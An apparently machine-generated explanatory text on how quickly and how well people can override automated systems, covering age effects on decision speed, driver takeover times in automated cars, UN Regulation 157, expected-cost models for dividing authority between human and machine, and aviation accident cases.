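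Jin and colleagues could not tell whether the additional time improved people's choices, because every option had two good points, two bad points and a neutral one, so no choice was wrong. Rydzewska, Nielek and colleagues (2024) used choices with a correct answer in *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*. Their 149 participants picked the best of three washing machines from a table of six features, each marked with one to six plus signs for importance. In the easy choices, looking at the most important feature was enough. In the hardest, participants could find the right answer only by multiplying each value by its importance and adding up the results (a weighted sum).

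In the first half of the experiment, people aged 19 to 30 chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 62% for those aged 42 to 53 and 58% for those aged 65 to 76. The oldest group was also clearly the slowest, but the middle-aged group was not reliably slower than the youngest. This differs from the sorting test, where middle-aged people's slower answers should be more accurate. Across all participants, time spent and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04).

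Working memory predicted accuracy better than age did, with a correlation of 0.50 compared with −0.35. Rydzewska and colleagues measured it by showing people a pattern of coloured squares for two seconds and asking them to reproduce it. Once the analysis included working memory, confidence with numbers and a sense of helplessness about infection (the study took place during the pandemic), age no longer had a direct effect on accuracy. This resembles Salthouse's simultaneity mechanism, in which people make errors because they cannot hold the pieces of information in mind long enough to combine them.

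The table showed every fact clearly and followed the usual design advice, which is worrying for overrides. Extra time and a neat table may therefore not be enough for an older reviewer if the judgement depends on combining many weighted facts. Feedback helped all age groups about equally.

### Experience and practice

Older people had little chance to use their knowledge in the washing machine task, because the importance of each feature was fixed in advance. Recognising words, however, draws on vocabulary, which keeps growing until at least 50. This probably explains why older adults gather evidence faster in that task. Among their 18 tasks, von Krause and colleagues found a similar advantage for older adults in telling nouns from adjectives, but not in telling words from non-words.

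By the same reasoning, an older loan officer who has read thousands of files might spot a wrong refusal sooner than a younger colleague, despite slower perception and movement. This is an inference from word tasks, and it should hold only while the machine's errors resemble ones the officer has seen before.

In simple tasks, greater difficulty often reduces older people's disadvantage. Theisen and colleagues found that older adults did relatively better on harder perceptual and word tasks. Veronika Lerche reported a similar result at TeaP, a conference of experimental psychologists: the younger group's lead in drift rate shrank on harder perceptual and verbal items, but not when people had to recognise things they had seen before. In the washing machine task, the age gap in accuracy was about the same at every level of difficulty.

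A stimulating life may also protect speed. *Evidence Accumulation Rate Moderates the Relationship* links lifelong exposure to enriched environments with smaller losses in response speed, especially among people whose brain signals showed that they gathered evidence slowly. The link doesn't prove that the environment kept people fast, since fast people may seek out more stimulating lives.

### Hurrying on demand

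If most of the slowing in middle age is caution, people could in principle be less cautious when an alarm sounds, but older adults seem to find this hard. Udoratina and colleagues describe an experiment with moving dots in which older adults set a higher threshold than younger ones and lowered it less when the experimenters asked for speed. In brain scans, people who adjusted their caution easily had stronger connections between two regions that help set the threshold. These connections were weaker in the older group, which may explain why they adjusted less.

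Other evidence in the same review suggests that the habit can change. With practice, older adults became much less cautious, almost matching younger people, but their non-decision time did not improve. People who have to override within a short window therefore have good reason to rehearse with the real deadline, which would probably help more than being told once to be quick.

Reluctance to hurry is not always a mistake either. If the 80-year-old from the worked example were only as cautious as the 20-year-old, their mean response time would drop from 1.56 to 1.16 seconds, but their error rate would rise from 3.9% to 9.5%, twice the younger person's rate at the same level of caution. Hurrying causes more errors when evidence builds up slowly. An earlier warning would help such a person more than pressure to decide faster, because it gives them more time to decide without raising the error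 rate.

### Should age decide who oversees a machine?

*Mental speed across the life-span*, a plain-language account of the sorting study, stresses how much people of the same age differ. It also mentions hiring policies as one place where the belief that older people think more slowly has real consequences. For example, an employer who reads that people slow down by 6 ms a year might set an age limit for work with short time windows.

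People's average response times in the sorting test had a standard deviation of 0.31 seconds, which is larger than the 0.24-second gap between ages 20 and 60. If response times at both ages followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen 60-year-old would be faster than a randomly chosen 20-year-old about 29% of the time. An age limit would therefore exclude many fast people and admit many slow ones.

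Differences between people also grow with age. Von Krause and Radev found that the spread in response times, caution and non-decision time widened steadily over the lifespan, but the spread in drift rate did not. Older people thus seem to differ more from one another in how careful they are and how quickly they see and move, but not in mental speed. In the grid choices studied by Jin and colleagues, the standard deviation of decision time was 14 seconds among students and 38 seconds among older adults. In both groups that is about two thirds of the average, so the relative spread hardly changed. But a time window is a fixed number of seconds, so one that suits the average older reviewer would be far too short for many other older reviewers.

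A better way to choose overseers is to test them on the job they will do, within its real time window. Scores on one task are a poor guide to performance on another, as the mixed results for drift rate show. For complicated cases, working memory is likely to predict performance better than age. The test has to measure errors as well as speed. Young adults are fast partly because they are less cautious, so a test of speed alone would favour people who accept more errors. When the time window is long, a 60-year-old's caution may be an advantage. Because speed declines more steeply after 60, test results become unreliable sooner from that age.

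A test for candidates should also include mistakes that nobody points out. In *Parsing the neural signatures of reduced error detection in older age*, Harty, Murphy and colleagues had people respond to some signals, hold back on others and report their own errors. Adults aged 65 to 88 were as accurate as those aged 18 to 35, but they reported substantially fewer of their errors, and their reports came later and at less regular intervals. The result may not carry over to noticing a machine's errors, which is a different task. But a candidate can do well on speed and accuracy and still miss errors, and a test that prompts a decision on every case would not reveal this.

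## How long do drivers need to take over from an automated car?

Researchers have timed thousands of people taking back control from an automated car, mostly in driving simulators, so this is one of the best-measured kinds of override. The times depend heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without waiting for an alert. Under conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over.

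Takeover time is the time between the car's request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the time from the same request until the car reaches the point where it can no longer drive itself, such as an obstacle or the end of the lane markings.

### From the request to stable control

A takeover goes through roughly these steps, some of which overlap:

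1. The car requests a takeover with a sound, a message or a vibration.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver's hands go to the wheel and the feet to the pedals.
4. The driver works out where the other vehicles are, what the problem is and what to do about it.
5. The driver makes the first deliberate input. Researchers usually count a turn of the steering wheel by 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by 10%.
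6. The driver settles into a steady speed and lane position.

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, timed several of these steps with 76 drivers in a simulator at Newcastle University. After a minute of automated driving, a stationary car blocked the lane, and drivers had 20 seconds to take over and steer around it. Drivers aged 20 to 35 who had been reading aloud from a tablet took 2.1 seconds to get their eyes on the road and their hands and feet in position. They took control with their first deliberate input after 3.1 seconds, but did not signal the lane change until 7.4 seconds, more than four seconds later. Some of that last delay was probably because they had plenty of time.

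Hands on the wheel are poor evidence that a driver understands the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different traffic situations. If drivers waited until they understood the traffic before reaching for the wheel, they would reach for it later in complicated situations. The movement seems closer to a reflex, which is one reason the review measures takeover time up to the first deliberate input rather than to the moment the hands reach the wheel.

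Even that input doesn't prove understanding. A driver who swerves straight into an occupied lane has an excellent takeover time.

### What makes a takeover faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of these measurements, pooling 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 mean takeover times, each for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. In another experiment, people who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds. Because the tasks differed so much, the average is a poor guide to how long a driver needs in any particular situation.

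The comparisons within studies are more useful, because they show what happened when researchers changed one condition and kept the rest the same.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
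| Visual task without a device in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Zhang and colleagues explain the first row by the difference between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to. Drivers with more time should be no less able to respond, but they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. In an older review that Zhang and colleagues cite, the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a time budget of three seconds and 3.04 seconds with one of seven. Drivers thus used about half of the extra four seconds to take over and had the other half left for steering or braking.

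Holding a device delays a takeover partly because drivers have to move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that drivers take longer to switch from holding a device to holding the wheel than to perceive and process the request. They advise against allowing handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover can occur, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 mean takeover times. It estimates a mean of 2.15 seconds for an urgent, audible request to a driver who is looking at something but not holding it. This rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device and to 2.58 if other road users are in the way. The model multiplies these effects, so a driver facing both needs about 3.25 seconds. A driver under partial automation, who is supposed to be watching the road already, needs 1.62 seconds in otherwise identical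 conditions.

The benefit of a takeover request is probably larger than the 0.58 seconds in the table, because the averages leave out drivers who never respond, and there may be more of them when the car makes no request.

### Why slow drivers matter more than the average

Nobody can take over in much less than half a second, but a person can take almost indefinitely long. Most takeover times are therefore clustered at the short end, with a long tail of slower ones. Suppose nine drivers take over after 2 seconds and a tenth, who has fallen asleep, after 9.2 seconds. Their mean is 2.72 seconds, the same as in the pooled studies, but seven seconds would not be enough for the tenth driver.

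Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times rise together (a correlation of 0.82). Conditions that slow the average driver thus tend to increase the variation between drivers, and the slowest may slow down by much more than the average driver does.

Studies also understate how long the slowest drivers take when they leave out those who never responded or test the same people repeatedly. Most of the studies (92 of 129) tested the same people under more than one condition, and drivers are about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car has driven faultlessly for months is more like a first-time participant. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot determine a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extremely rare cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel.

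Simulators could also make people slower than they would be on the road, since a simulated crash can't hurt them. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. But those drivers were probably test drivers who were watching the road, so the figure isn't much use for estimating how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

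### How much time should a car give?

Very short time budgets are dangerous. In one experiment described by Li and colleagues, which tested three budgets between 1.5 and 2.8 seconds, some drivers crashed with each. Researchers often use a budget of seven seconds. In one test of that budget at 120 km/h, drivers took over after an average of 2.9 seconds but still had a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues compare experiments whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

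Researchers disagree partly because they define a good outcome differently. Some count collisions, while others measure how hard drivers brake, how steadily they steer or how comfortable they feel. These measures can conflict, because a driver who brakes abruptly may stay further from the obstacle but have a less comfortable ride.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U. They are poor when the time budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, improve as the budget grows past it, and decline again when the budget is far too long. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the decline. When the budget is far too long, safety mostly stops improving rather than getting worse, but the takeover becomes less efficient and drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm, which could become dangerous if they ignore it. However, older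 people in one of the reviewed studies preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15, so "far too long" may be longer than designers expect. Liang and colleagues describe the curve as qualitative and call for experiments to measure it.

Instead of a fixed budget, they suggest

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from sensors that track the driver's hands, feet and eyes. The buffer allows time to carry out the manoeuvre and covers errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from the time budgets that earlier experiments recommended. The remaining buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, so more than two thirds of a good budget may come after the driver's first input.

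The formula makes sense but is hard to apply. Drivers take longer to take over when they are given more time, so the predicted takeover time depends on the time budget. The buffer may also have to grow with the takeover time, because situations that take longer to understand are often harder to drive through. The range of the car's sensors also limits how much warning it can give. At 130 km/h, each additional second of warning requires detecting the problem 36 metres further ahead.

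A long time budget also helps little if the driver cannot see the problem. Li's group at Newcastle had earlier tested the same 20-second scenario in thick fog, with visibility of about 100 metres. The 76 drivers had 50 collisions or near misses in the fog runs. On the motorway, the car was going 60 mph (97 km/h), so a driver who kept that speed would have seen the obstacle less than four seconds before reaching it, however early they had taken the wheel. Drivers were told to take over but not why. A message such as "stationary car ahead, your lane" would probably have helped more than another ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard is do not shorten takeover time, but they note that such requests could still improve what drivers do next.

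### Are older drivers slower?

People respond more slowly in laboratory tests as they age, but driving experiments have given mixed results on whether this delays a takeover. Zhang and colleagues found no clear age effect in the six studies that compared age groups, even though most of those groups were decades apart in age. Across all the studies they analyzed, groups with a higher average age took somewhat longer. But older people tended to be in different experiments, including less urgent ones, and age had no significant effect once the statistical model accounted for such differences.

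Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, also found no difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers. Drivers had seven seconds to take over and were either talking on a hands-free phone or doing nothing else, in light, medium or heavy traffic. Averaged over the six combinations of phone use and traffic, which Liang and colleagues list, younger drivers took 3.26 seconds and older drivers 3.11. The older group braked more often and harder, and kept a larger safety margin before a possible collision. Heavier traffic and the phone affected both groups equally.

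The Newcastle experiments, by contrast, suggest that older drivers take longer. In the experiment that varied the weather, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and older drivers took 4.33. Li and colleagues then compared drivers who had been reading aloud with drivers who had been watching the road.

| Average time after the request | Aged 20–35, watching the road | Aged 60–81, watching the road | Aged 20–35, reading aloud | Aged 60–81, reading aloud |
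|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet in position | 1.30 s | 1.37 s | 2.12 s | 2.92 s |
| First deliberate input | 2.60 s | 2.35 s | 3.10 s | 4.47 s |
| Signal for the lane change | 6.58 s | 6.56 s | 7.41 s | 10.09 s |

Older drivers who were watching the road took over slightly sooner than younger ones. After reading, they took over 1.37 seconds later and fell further behind at each step. They also steered less steadily. Nobody crashed, and only one takeover, by an older driver who had been reading, came dangerously close. The two papers should probably count as a single piece of evidence, because they have the same number of drivers with the same average ages.

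*Takeover performance of older drivers in automated driving* (Gasne, Paire-Ficout and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 14 studies. Five found that older drivers performed worse, judged by both the time and the quality of the takeover. The review concludes that most of the articles found older drivers slower overall, while results on quality were mixed, so some of the other nine studies may also have found slowing.

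Most of these experiments used short drives. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) describes a longer drive under partial automation, with hazards after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes. The 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) took longer to respond than the 40 younger drivers (average age 37.2). The older drivers also braked or swerved more sharply and kept to their lane less steadily, even though they were less drowsy and spent less time looking at other things.

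Much of the disagreement seems to come from what drivers were doing before the request. In the Newcastle experiment, the same older drivers were no slower than the younger ones when they had been watching the road, but much slower when they had been reading. They had to read aloud from a tablet 45 degrees to the left of the steering wheel until the request came, whereas drivers on the phone in Körber's experiment could look at the road whenever they liked. At the yearly rate of slowing found in the word-sorting test, the Newcastle groups, whose average ages were 26 and 71, would be expected to differ by about 0.4 seconds. The gap after reading was more than three times as large, so the ability to switch tasks and reassess the traffic probably matters more here than simple response speed.

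Urgency may also contribute, since everyone has to hurry with seven seconds, while 20 seconds leaves more room for personal habits. But it can't be the main reason, because drivers in the Newcastle experiment always had 20 seconds, and the age gap appeared only after they had been reading.

Many older drivers also compensate for slower responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may take over promptly even when they don't need to, and become less absorbed in other tasks. An experiment that requires drivers to read prevents the second kind of compensation, so it could overstate the age gap in everyday driving. But drivers in the Coventry study could choose whether to do something else, and the older group's caution still did not make up for their slower takeovers.

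The choice of participants also affects the results. "Older" can mean 60 or 80, and in laboratory tests the slowing with age becomes steeper between those ages. Volunteers for a simulator study are also likely to be fitter and more confident than other drivers of their age. In the Newcastle sample, 23 of the 39 older drivers drove more than 6,000 miles a year, compared with 9 of the 37 younger ones, many of whom were students. The older drivers' greater experience may have hidden some of the effect of age. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing people over 80, the group for which these experiments provide the least evidence.

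For a car that adapts its time budget, the driver's activity is therefore more informative than their age. With a six-second buffer, the average older driver in the Newcastle experiment would need a takeover request 8.4 seconds ahead when watching the road and 10.5 seconds ahead when reading.

### What the rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. A treaty record from the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it, and according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, cars with such systems in Britain are approved under the same regulation. It sets no minimum warning in seconds before a hazard. The car must request a takeover early enough to provide "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the sequence is as follows:

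- **At the request:** the car's screens stop showing films or other material unrelated to driving.
- **Within 4 seconds:** the car makes the warning more insistent.
- **After 10 seconds at the earliest:** the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
- **After stopping:** the hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again without manual input.

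The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins this manoeuvre, but the road may not stay clear for that long. If a load falls from a lorry, the car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem, however close the load is. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

The rule is stricter for events the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 163 metres and nine seconds. The request therefore has to come at least 19 seconds before the car must be stationary, unless the car slows down earlier. That is far longer than the average driver needed in nearly all the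 experiments.

The regulation also requires the car to check for drivers who are asleep or absent, by monitoring at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected both in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. The car could therefore drive for about 45 seconds with its driver asleep before making the request. If the driver doesn't wake up, the car stops, possibly in a live motorway lane if it can't change lanes by itself.

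A UN forum has since gone beyond lane keeping by approving the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June and says manufacturers have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. A car with nobody at the wheel can't rely on a human response to stop safely.

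A lane keeping system stops the car automatically if the driver responds too slowly, but it gives less protection to a driver who responds too quickly. Under Regulation 157, drivers switch the system off by holding the wheel and steering normally, and the experiments show that they can do this seconds before they have worked out what to do. Once the system is off, the car no longer counts down to a stop, and the driver has to deal with a situation they may not yet understand.

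## Who should decide when there is little time?

An automated lane keeping system normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond, then stops the car if they don't. To set this rule, regulators had to decide when stopping the car becomes better than waiting longer for the driver. The same question comes up wherever a machine can act faster than the person overseeing it. The answer depends on how often each of them is wrong, how much harm their errors do and how likely the person is to respond in time.

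### Comparing errors

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Either can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The test uses the probability of both errors for each, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and how often failures occur. It assigns the job to whichever has the better expected value, which is the average result over many occasions.

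If only errors have a cost, the comparison can be written as

expected cost per occasion = p · m · M + (1 − p) · f · F,

where p is the probability of a failure, m the probability of missing one, f the probability of a false alarm when all is well, and M and F are the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

In an example with invented numbers, a failure occurs on one occasion in 100, a missed failure does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. The person misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal occasions, while the machine misses 10% and raises a false alarm on 1%. Over 1,000 occasions, the person's errors do about 50 + 20 = 70 units of harm and the machine's do about 100 + 10 = 110, so the person should decide.

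If failures were much rarer, the machine would be the better choice, even with both candidates' accuracy unchanged. With one failure in 10,000 occasions, nearly all the loss comes from false alarms, and the machine raises half as many. The two candidates perform equally well at about one failure in 500 occasions.

The comparison becomes harder when the machine has failed. A broken sensor can cause a bad decision and also mislead the software that checks the decision, so the machine may miss nearly all failures of this kind even if it misses few others. An automatic check is much more useful if it has its own sensor.

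### Adding the clock

Sheridan and Parasuraman's test counts a correct answer equally whether it takes one second or a minute. Toshiyuki Inagaki, whose lecture on aircraft accidents came up earlier, built models in which late decisions have a cost too. The simplest way to add time to the test is to count a correct human judgement only if it arrives within the time window:

chance that the person prevents the harm = q · (1 − m),

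where q is the probability of responding in time. This treats speed and accuracy as independent, which flatters people, since they make more errors when they hurry.

To see how q depends on the window, suppose that response times follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of slow responses. The illustration below uses a median of 2.4 seconds and a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then 2.72 seconds, the same as the average takeover time in the pooled driving studies, but those covered such different tasks that nobody should use these percentages to set a real window. The share of responses that arrive within T seconds is

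q = Φ((ln T − ln 2.4) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column is for people who take 20% longer, which is about the gap between older and younger drivers in the Newcastle experiment that varied the weather.

| Time window | Responses in time | Responses in time, people 20% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4% | 2% |
| 3 s | 67% | 53% |
| 5 s | 93% | 87% |
| 10 s | 99.8% | 99.4% |

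Being slower lowers the chance of responding in time by 14 percentage points when the window is three seconds, but by less than half a point when it is ten. Age therefore matters most when time is short, unless it is so short that almost everyone is too late. In this example, the gap is widest when the window is about 2.6 seconds, which is close to the typical response time.

We can apply these shares to the earlier comparison, in which one occasion in 100 is a failure. If the machine always responds in time, its errors still total 110 units. The person's errors total 72 units with a ten-second window, but rise to 136 with five seconds and 375 with three, because each late response counts as a miss. The person should decide when the window is longer than about 5.7 seconds, and the machine when it is shorter. For people who are 20% slower, the threshold is 6.8 seconds, so with a six-second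 window the machine should decide in their place.

A person's response time also depends on what they have come to expect from the machine. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment with 20 students and a cruise control system that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, the students had to take over. In the first three trials they had to recognize this need themselves, and in the next seven an alert signaled it. In the eleventh trial the alert failed, and the students responded significantly later. A value of q measured with working alerts is therefore too optimistic for situations where the alert fails.

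### When is an attempt worthwhile?

Someone who already has the authority to override must decide whether to use it. Let b be the probability that the machine is wrong, given what the person has seen so far. An override that arrives in time gains B if the machine is wrong and costs C if it is right. A late override gains nothing and may do damage, L. Trying is worthwhile if

q · b · B > q · (1 − b) · C + (1 − q) · L.

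If a late attempt does no damage, L is zero and q cancels out. For example, pressing "cancel" on a payment does no harm if the payment has already gone through. The condition becomes b > C/(B + C), so a slow person should try in the same cases as a fast one. If a successful override gains 100 units and an unnecessary one loses 10, trying is worthwhile when the machine is more than about 9% likely to be wrong.

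When late attempts do damage, speed matters. The next table uses the same response times and sets that damage at 20 units.

| Time window | How likely the machine must be to be wrong | The same, for people 20% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 18% | 25% |
| 5 s | 10% | 12% |
| 10 s | 9% | 9% |

When time is short, a slower person needs stronger evidence to justify stepping in, but gathering evidence takes time. Each extra second of looking makes the person more certain about whether the machine is wrong, but lowers the chance that an override will still work.

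### The last seconds before takeoff

Airline pilots face this problem when an engine fails during the takeoff run. They work out a takeoff decision speed, called V1, from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. Under the standard rule, they should abandon the takeoff if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that pilots have only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time they have to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and pull back the throttles. An aircraft moving at 150 knots covers 77 metres of runway every second. A decision to stop that was right when the engine failed can be disastrous two seconds later, so a late override can do great damage.

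Inagaki's probability model allows for errors by both the machine and the pilot. The sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can mistake a burst tyre or a bird strike for an engine failure, or hesitate because it is unclear whether the alert is genuine. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide.

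When the aircraft is far below V1, the pilot should have authority. When it is almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate because they can't tell whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. The argument for the computer depends on the pilot's likely delay, not on machines being better in general. The proof, which holds only within the model, shows that a changeover point exists, but an airline would need real data on error rates and consequences to work out where it is.

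The usual alert, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it with little time to decide. Inagaki also proved that such warnings do not reduce accidents in rejected takeoffs, and suggested that the display should show "Go" or "Abort" instead. That might let pilots keep authority throughout, but in experiments Inagaki ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

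A pilot who sees "Abort" with one second left can hardly check whether the computer is right, so in practice the computer has made the decision. Formally leaving the decision to the pilot helps only when the pilot already knows the message is wrong and can ignore it.

### Warning or acting

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, carried the analysis over to cars and compared warnings with automatic action when the computer can make mistakes. In one of their cases, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer has to recognise the danger, with probability s, and notice that the driver is not braking, with probability d. If these two functions fail independently, then

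chance that automatic braking prevents the accident = s · d

chance that a warning prevents it = s · d · r,

where r is the probability that the driver responds properly to the warning. Since r cannot exceed 1, a warning never prevents more accidents than automatic braking. Suppose that s is 95%, d is 99% and r is 67%, the share of responses that fit a three-second window in the illustration above. Automatic braking then prevents 94% of the accidents and a warning 63%.

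The computer is equally likely to mistake a safe situation for a dangerous one whether it brakes or warns, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless braking can lead to a crash from behind. Safe situations are also far more common than dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 situations in a million are dangerous and occur when the driver is inattentive, and that the computer misjudges one safe situation in 10,000. In a million situations, automatic braking would prevent about nine accidents and brake needlessly about 100 times. Whether this is better than a warning depends on how many of those 100 cause a crash, so choosing between them requires the two formulas and also the harm done by each kind of error, which Sheridan and Parasuraman's test includes.

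The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. An automatic brake can wait until the last moment when braking would still work, but a warning must come earlier to give the driver time to respond. Drivers may also want to see the danger for themselves before braking. Inagaki imagines a driver on a dark road whose car warns of an obstacle that the driver cannot see. If the driver keeps looking instead of braking, it may become too late to brake while they are still wondering whether the alarm was false.

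In the other case that Inagaki and Sheridan analysed, the driver starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. Under what they call hard protection, the driver's car ignores the steering for a while. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong about the danger, the driver cannot make a safe lane change.

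When Inagaki and two colleagues tested such systems in a driving simulator, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. The computer made no errors in these experiments, so bad interventions do not explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does something they failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing something they want to do. Soft protection can also be safer, because a driver who is changing lanes to escape a hazard that the computer has not detected can still complete the lane change.

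### Evidence from the cockpit

TCAS gives airline pilots five seconds to respond to its instructions but leaves the flying to them. It occasionally issues unnecessary instructions. According to Inagaki, pilots may disregard an instruction if they are definitely sure it is wrong.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The system had told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but both descended. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) attributes the collision to a pilot's decision to follow air traffic control instead of TCAS. The crew told to climb did act but followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, so slowness was not the main problem.

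The collision also shows that an override can be more dangerous than the person making it realises. TCAS coordinates its instructions between the two aircraft, so a pilot who does the opposite flies towards the other aircraft's escape path. An automatic manoeuvre would have prevented this collision, but it would also turn every unnecessary instruction into an unnecessary climb or descent. A strict rule that TCAS takes priority over the controller has much smaller drawbacks, and pilots no longer have to decide within five seconds which instruction to follow.

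The automatic ground collision avoidance system on combat aircraft, by contrast, takes control if the pilot does not respond to its warning. Inagaki argues that a machine may act without an order if the operator has approved this kind of life-saving action beforehand. The person still makes a decision, but does so earlier, when there is time to think.

The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 supports a more limited kind of machine authority. When the ground proximity alarm sounded, the pilots immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend faster. Inagaki believes that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if the brakes had retracted automatically. A pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes at once, so automatic retraction would rarely be a mistake, and it would help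 pilots do what they were already trying to do.

But machines often fail to detect what the pilot intends. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot counteracted the pilot's push on the controls as if it were a disturbance, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Giving the autopilot more power to resist the pilot would not have helped.

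Handing control back to people can be just as dangerous. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust without making clear to the crew how much it was correcting. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. In 1994 an ATR-72 was flying near Chicago with ice on its wings. The autopilot counteracted a pull to the right until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover.

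Sheridan and Nadler, drawing on a book by Asaf Degani, conclude that pilots have caused disasters both by switching automation off in an emergency, when their own recovery was wrong or too slow, and by leaving it on when it could not cope. So neither trusting the automation nor taking over at once is a safe general rule. In both of these accidents, the autopilot masked the problem until most of the time available to respond had passed. A warning that it was nearing its limit would have given the crews more time without reducing their authority.

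The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a clear warning against assuming that people will react quickly enough. One plane crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had switches to override it, some that could move the nose back up and others that cut power to the motor MCAS was using.

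The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to the unexpected nose-down movement without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. In the accidents, that fault also set off several other alerts, which the crews had to make sense of all at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that official guidance assumed a response within four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten in a simulator. If the median were ten seconds and response times were spread as in the illustration, about 3% of responses would come within four seconds.

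Giving the machine more authority would have made things worse, since the machine was the source of the error. Applying the expected-value test with Boeing's figures would not have helped either, because Boeing overestimated the pilots' chance of responding in time.

### Must a person always have the final say?

Charles Billings, who worked on aviation at NASA, and David Woods of Ohio State University are known for the principle of human-centred automation. As Inagaki summarises it, a person must always keep final authority over the machine. On the scale of levels of automation, this rules out level 6 and above, where the computer can act without approval.

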